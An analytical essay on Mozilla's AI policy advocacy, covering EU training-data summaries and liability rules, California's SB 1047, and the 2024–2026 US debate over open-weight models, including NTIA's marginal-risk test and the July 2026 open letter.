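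The quality is mostly mediocre. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and xAI's Grok 4.5 a C for both. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so rightsholders couldn't look up which pages the developer had used. Some, such as Mistral, did not name their crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them.

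Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee a good summary of its training data. DeepSeek-V4 received two D+ grades, far below the grades of open projects such as Apertus that also publish their data. Mistral Small 4, which Mozilla added to Firefox's Smart Window in September, received two Cs. Mozilla funded the development of the grading method.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Tech commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a summary, had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission can repeat an unanswered request and then fine the company for not replying. It can also order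 corrections to a summary or fine the provider for breaking the rule itself. The requests are a preliminary step towards a possible formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), and no fine over a summary appears to have followed by early December.

Even complete summaries might not achieve what Mozilla wants. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that lists of data don't produce accountability while developers' practices, standards and reasons remain hidden. The blueprint would have exposed some of this by requiring developers to explain why they chose their filters, but the Commission left that requirement out.

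### Proving harm in court

A training-data summary may help someone suspect that a model is biased, but it does not entitle them to compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. It kept the usual fault-based liability, under which claimants must prove that the defendant did something wrong and that this caused their loss. But if a claimant showed that the defendant had breached certain duties, such as those in the AI Act, courts would presume the causal link, and the defendant could try to disprove it.

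Mozilla thought this would still defeat most claimants, and gave the example of a woman who is rejected for a job because the employer's screening tool learned from biased data. She may never find out that the employer used AI, or that she can sue. If she does, she has to work out whether the employer or one of several developers was at fault. She can ask them for evidence, but she has to know what to request, and they can refuse. To get a court order, she must make a plausible case that the system harmed her before she has seen the documents that might show it. Even if she gets the documents, they are written for regulators and technical inspectors, so she needs to hire an expert to find evidence of fault in them.

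Mozilla asked legislators to make developers and companies that use high-risk AI disclose more to the public, and to consider making defendants pay some or all of the cost of experts. It also asked them to consider making the defendant prove it was not at fault when a claim was plausible and sufficiently substantiated. Mozilla wanted better access to evidence about systems outside the high-risk category as well. These proposals address the weakest point in the Commission's draft, which offered claimants a helpful presumption but made them prove a technical breach before they could use it.

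The brief also recommended changes to the AI Act, and the final Act includes some of them. Employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help decide on their applications, and anyone can complain to a regulator about a breach. Mozilla wanted every organisation that uses a high-risk system to register it publicly, but the Act requires this mainly of public authorities. The omnibus postponed the duty to inform applicants, along with other high-risk rules, to December 2027.

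In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed liability directive because it foresaw no agreement, which left claimants to rely on the differing laws of 27 countries. Mozilla then published a report it had commissioned from Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, on the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding out who is responsible when several companies contribute to one system. According to Mozilla's summary, Botero Arcila proposes that legislators first choose a type of liability, then divide it among the companies involved, and then decide how to make up for the claimant's lack of information. Companies would normally share responsibility where someone can show fault. Claimants would have easier access to evidence, and their burden of proof would be lighter or shift to the companies. Courts and regulators would apply stricter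 liability in some cases.

### Liability without fault

One EU law on AI harm, the new Product Liability Directive, did survive. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt it, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order disclosure and can presume a defect or causation where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It would not help the rejected applicant, because it does not cover discrimination alone.

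The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's free model into a medical app that injures a patient, the patient can sue the company but not the volunteer. This follows the same principle as Mozilla's 2022 proposal for open models in the AI Act.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, wanted a much stricter regime. In the institute's position paper on the AI Liability Directive, Fernandez (2023) recommended strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for general-purpose systems trained with more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Fernandez argued that fault is the wrong test when even experts can't explain why a model produced a particular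 output, because a judge has no sound way to decide how much care was enough. Under a fault-based rule, a developer that takes every expected precaution also pays nothing for the harm that still occurs, so it has less reason to limit a dangerous activity.

Fernandez was also concerned about downstream developers. The terms of service of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI all excluded liability for most kinds of damage, and four of the five capped any remaining liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. Under the institute's proposal, the original and downstream developers would be jointly liable to the injured person and could then recover money from each other. Mozilla also worried about large companies passing on responsibility, but it proposed making fault easier to prove. That would help when a developer hides evidence of carelessness, but not when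 a carefully built system harms someone, a case in which strict liability protects the victim better.

The two organisations disagree most clearly about open models. Fernandez wanted the directive to cover them whether or not they were commercial, with a possible exception for purely academic use. One reason was that developers can't enforce safeguards on released weights. Another was that companies might label unsafe systems "open source" to avoid liability, a form of open-washing, which Mozilla had also warned about. But strict liability would probably lead many volunteers who earn nothing from their models to stop publishing, including those whose models are harmless. The Product Liability Directive's commercial test avoids this but leaves some victims with nobody to sue if a free model harms them directly.

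### California's SB 1047

Mozilla faced a related question in California in 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Before training one, a developer had to adopt a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives, including copies that other people had modified, would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harms included attacks that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

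In a letter of August 8, Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face objected that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only as not meaning full or practical certainty. They compared a general-purpose model to a word processor, whose developer can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The analogy is weak because the bill concerned catastrophes, not ordinary crime, and because a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities, while a model that could guide someone through building a biological weapon would add greatly to that person's.

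Their objection about derivatives was stronger. The letter argued that a developer acting in good faith might be unable to find tests that gave the required assurance, especially for modified versions. A company that runs a closed model can monitor and block its users, but the publisher of open weights would have had to predict what strangers might do with a copy.

The three organisations also criticised the bill for letting a new state agency decide from 2027 which models were covered. They feared that start-ups and universities would soon pass the compute threshold, and wanted the law to require updates to the threshold as AI proved safe. But the bill also kept the $100 million minimum cost, which few start-ups and hardly any university projects would reach.

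Wiener announced amendments a week after the letter. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in US law, and dropped the new agency, although a board kept a role in setting the thresholds. People who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties. Wiener argued that this protected the great majority of people who adapt open models. It helped the models' publishers less, because the original developer still had to take reasonable care over modifications that cost less than $10 million.

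When the bill passed at the end of August, Mozilla acknowledged "many of the positive changes" but asked Governor Gavin Newsom to pursue alternatives. Mozilla repeated its objection to the thresholds and argued that the bill would further concentrate AI in a few large companies. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29 for a largely different reason. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

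Some of Mozilla's objections are consistent with its position in Europe, where it had also opposed putting every duty on the original developer. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risks, but not to guarantee a result. The complaint about thresholds is less consistent with that position. Mozilla welcomed the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, even though the Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold and has no minimum cost to protect smaller developers.

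Mozilla asked the EU and California for conflicting definitions of open source. In Brussels, it wanted only licences without restrictions on use to qualify for the exemptions. In the letter to Wiener, it asked California to broaden the bill's definition to include models that developers release with "some legal or technical limitations", which would have covered licences like Llama's. Mozilla may have accepted that wording as a compromise with its co-signatories, and the letter did suggest consulting the Open Source Initiative.

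## The US debate on open-weight models, 2023 to 2026

People who want to restrict the publication of model weights start from the fact that it can't be undone. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to its models but keeps their weights private, told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". The quotation comes from an opponent, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* By his summary, Amodei's reason was that once weights are public, no one can monitor abuse or revoke access. Amodei made the same points in a post for Anthropic in July 2026 and added that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open models.

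A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can filter requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that a developer who publishes the weights loses those controls. Anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests, at far less cost than training a new one, and then share the altered copy. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party can control it. People who run a model on their own machines send no data to its developer, which protects a hospital's patient records but also hides a criminal's requests.

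Users can also jailbreak closed models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards, but the developers can respond. Open weights may help attackers do this, because tricks developed on an open model sometimes work on closed ones. In its 2024 comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Mozilla counted research into such tricks as a benefit of open models, since it has led closed developers to fix serious flaws. The research can help both attackers and developers, but only closed developers can apply the fixes to every copy of their model.

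### The 2024 consultation

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public on open-weight models and report back. The department's NTIA published a request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26, with comments due by March 27. NTIA asked about the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and what the government should do. Biden's order defined dual-use foundation models as those with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, health or the economy. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control.

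NTIA gave reasons for caution about both restrictions and openness. Small businesses and universities were already adapting open models, and NTIA worried that innovation would suffer if only a few organisations had access to the technology. Its first question was how to define "open" and "widely available", and it appears in *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) by SIIA, a software trade association.

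Mozilla's Surman had already warned the Senate in a written statement that a restrictive licensing regime would make a few dominant companies "AI's gatekeepers". For the NTIA consultation, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, drafted a joint letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, as the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* confirms. They sent the letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), on March 25 with the signatures of 23 organisations and 24 academics. The organisations ranged from the National Fair Housing Alliance to the free-market R Street Institute.

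The signatories argued that open models make it cheaper to start a business or reproduce an experiment, and easier for outsiders to check a system for discrimination. They accepted that openness could make some risks worse, and in those cases wanted the government to enforce laws against the particular harm, such as civil rights law, instead of restricting general-purpose software. They also asked it to develop measures of risk that did not rely solely on training compute. One of their sources, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, had argued that compute measures what a developer spends, and that nobody had shown it to predict a model's effects on society. Mozilla accepted the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, to which the same criticism applies.

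The letter's legal argument was more speculative. The signatories suggested that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment, because US courts had treated the source code of encryption software as protected speech. They acknowledged in a footnote that one of the two decisions they cited had been withdrawn for a rehearing. A court could also well distinguish weights from source code, because programmers read and discuss source code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way.

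Mozilla sent its own submission on March 27. According to Mozilla's summary (2024), it described the many components that can be open, then argued that openness helps competition, science and independent scrutiny, and that badly designed rules could endanger US leadership in AI. Mozilla also disputed warnings about "unknown unknown" security risks and accused prominent AI companies of using fears of misuse to cover "a clear agenda to stifle competition". Some companies probably do benefit from such fears, but that doesn't show the fears are unfounded.

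### How the marginal-risk test works

The letter's most influential request was that officials judge open models by their marginal risk. In its example, officials should ask how easy disinformation campaigns already are with a closed image generator such as DALL-E 3, or with Photoshop, before blaming open models for making such campaigns easier.

If a propagandist wants 1,000 fake photographs of a flood and a closed generator refuses 200 of the requests, an open model with its safeguards removed adds at most 200 images, and fewer if the propagandist makes some of those in Photoshop. Even the extra images may do little harm. The letter cites the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that the cost of producing disinformation is not what limits campaigns. In this example the marginal risk is small, and a ban on open image generators would achieve little.

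Now suppose the closed generator improves and refuses 950 of the 1,000 requests. The open model then adds up to 950 images, although it hasn't changed. Its marginal risk depends on safeguards elsewhere, and if those improve after the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them. A single assessment at the time of release therefore leaves out part of the risk. This omission matters more for a task such as designing a pathogen, where an amateur has no comparable substitute, than for fake photographs, which people could still make with Photoshop.

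NTIA adopted the test and made it stricter. Officials deciding whether to restrict a future release also had to compare it with open models already in circulation. This makes sense because restricting a new model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But it can also be used to justify a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. NTIA recognised part of this problem, and cautioned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

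### NTIA's answer

NTIA received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions then or to rule them out for the future. It also found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could find on the internet. The added risk of cyberattacks was unclear, and NTIA thought it might come mostly from phishing and other deception in the near term. These findings concerned the models of mid-2024, which were far weaker than those of 2026.

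NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a risk crossed one, possibly by restricting access to weights. Open models tend to match the best closed models within months or years, so NTIA wanted officials to test closed models for early warnings of dangerous abilities. It called this delay the "policymaking runway". Officials have to act during it because restrictions come too late once an open model has a dangerous ability.

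NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks. It also acknowledged that most research examined models that developers had already released, so researchers might find proof of a danger only after the model was public. The case for waiting therefore depended on a monitoring system that the government had not yet built.

In *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, Mozilla welcomed NTIA's decision not to restrict open models, its use of marginal risk, and its treatment of openness as a spectrum. Mozilla also supported the plans for research and for more government expertise. NTIA's report matched much of what Mozilla had requested, though Mozilla was one of hundreds of commenters, and NTIA noted that commenters generally agreed on the marginal-risk approach. Mozilla then asked for public investment in open-source AI and for a role for the agencies responsible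 for civil rights, competition and science.

### Comments to other agencies

Mozilla's other 2024 submissions dealt with rules that seemed to have been written with closed models in mind. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, had drafted advice on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Mozilla objected that the draft assumed one organisation would develop a model, run it and monitor its use. Open models often pass through several independent groups, and the first has no control over what the last one does.

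Mozilla suggested that NIST describe "gradients of access", from a chat window to a full download, and list the risks of each level. This would have made the guidance more precise about the danger of releasing weights, a danger Mozilla is sometimes inclined to play down. Mozilla also asked for lighter requirements for small projects, including some whose models might affect public safety, and acknowledged that this could add risk.

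Mozilla recommended that the Bureau of Industry and Security review the compute thresholds for its reporting rule every six months, so that the rule would continue to cover only the most advanced models. It did not oppose reporting as such, and suggested that the agency ask developers about their training data and safety test results. But it called export controls on open-source AI a "blunt instrument" that would be hard to enforce.

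In March 2025 Mozilla responded to the Trump administration's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. It asked for policies that put openness, competition and accountability first, and warned that a handful of companies were positioned to control the major AI systems. The plan, which the White House published that July, encouraged the development of open-weight models.

### Chinese models and the letter of July 2026

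The debate changed after June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no other way to comply in time. Lawfare reported that they returned on July 1. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian criticised the lack of rules for switching off such a model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order could drive users to downloadable models that neither developers nor governments can switch off, including Chinese ones.

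In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In his post for Anthropic that month, Amodei cited reports that some US officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Mozilla signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on July 24, 2026, along with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others. The letter had 25 signatories when it first appeared. By about July 28, the marketing news site PPC Land reported 77, including Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed models. A copy on Microsoft's website in August listed about 270. Many signatories would profit from widespread use of open models, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them.

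The signatories argued that open weights let companies and public institutions choose a model that suits each task, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They urged the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. That admission went further than the 2024 letter, which had asked officials for evidence of such risks. But the signatories also argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

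They also defended distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. They called it a widely used technique and asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, but didn't explain when using a competitor's outputs becomes unlawful. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the defense of distillation the letter's one surprise. Anthropic had already complained to the Senate in June that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it, Quartz (2026) reports.

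Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning US businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop terrorists or hostile governments. He agreed with the signatories that any measures against distillation should be targeted, but he wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale copying because such copying lets Chinese developers make up for their shortage of advanced chips. He also wanted the US to keep those chips out of China.

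The main disagreement was over testing. Amodei wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. He doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter, by contrast, favoured protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard works for products a company can recall or repair, but proof of harm from open weights could come too late. Tests before release would also provide the evidence of marginal risk that Mozilla had asked for in 2024. Amodei conceded that the tests would need China's cooperation to be effective.

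### Can revoking access stop misuse?

Krikorian answered Amodei's older argument on July 31. He wrote that a company's power to revoke access comes from its contract with its users, so it applies only to its own customers, and the people Amodei fears "were never customers". Most developers of the best open models are beyond the US government's reach. Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop.

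This is a good argument against expecting much from a US ban. Criminals can download DeepSeek's models whatever American companies do, and Amodei himself accepts that a ban on business use wouldn't affect them. But Krikorian is wrong to treat misusers and customers as separate groups. If only closed models can do something dangerous, anyone who wants that ability has to become a customer, steal the weights or do without. The company can refuse a customer's requests, notice a pattern of misuse and close the account. Revoking access does little about abilities that open models already have, but it can still help with new ones. The existence of two million open models doesn't change this, because most are far less capable than the best ones.

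He also observed that the loudest safety arguments came around the time models became cheap, but said this was not evidence of a conspiracy. Amodei says he gave his warning three years earlier.

Krikorian thinks the debate should focus on the "harness", the software around a model that determines what it can see, remember and do. The same model can run a nurse's advice line or a telephone scam, depending on the harness. He wants developers to keep this layer open so that users can change suppliers. His argument about competition is sound, but as a safety measure, focusing on the harness has the same limit as the Columbia Convening's system-level approach, because scammers build their own harnesses.

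### Mozilla's usage and revenue figures

Krikorian wrote that open models do "about a third of the world's AI work" but collect about 4 percent of the money. Both figures come from Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report of July 2026. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026), the third refers only to tokens that pass through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. MIT Sloan puts OpenRouter's share of world spending on running AI models at about 1 percent, and quotes a researcher who says its users are unusually willing to use open models.

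The share also changes quickly. On OpenRouter between May and September 2025, closed models handled close to 80 percent of the tokens and took nearly 96 percent of the revenue, which may be the source of Mozilla's 4 percent figure. If so, Krikorian's comparison combines figures from different periods. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives the usage figure in Mozilla's report as 20 percent, not a third. By June 2026, open models had reached 69 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, according to a count by the investor Tunguz. The figures do support the narrower claim that open models' share of revenue is much smaller than their share of usage.

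Mozilla also reported that 79 percent of the developers it surveyed use open models but only 51 percent have put them into production, compared with 63 percent for closed models. SlashData, which ran the survey, blamed the gap on a lack of tools and support. That finding strengthens the case for public investment and also points to a market that Mozilla hopes to serve.

Mozilla put the average performance gap between open and closed models at just 3 percent. If that is right, NTIA's runway, the time officials have to react before open models match a closed model's dangerous new ability, has become very short. But the delay may be longer for the abilities that matter most. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, notes that closed models still lead on reasoning and complex tasks carried out by agents, and NTIA had singled out better multi-step reasoning as a possible source of weapons risk.

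### Formal consultation since 2024

It is unclear whether any US agency has formally consulted on open weights specifically since NTIA did in 2024. The later requests for input from NIST, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the White House covered AI risks or AI policy more broadly. In the summer of 2026 Mozilla argued its case in an open letter and in the press, but officials have no duty to consider arguments made there.
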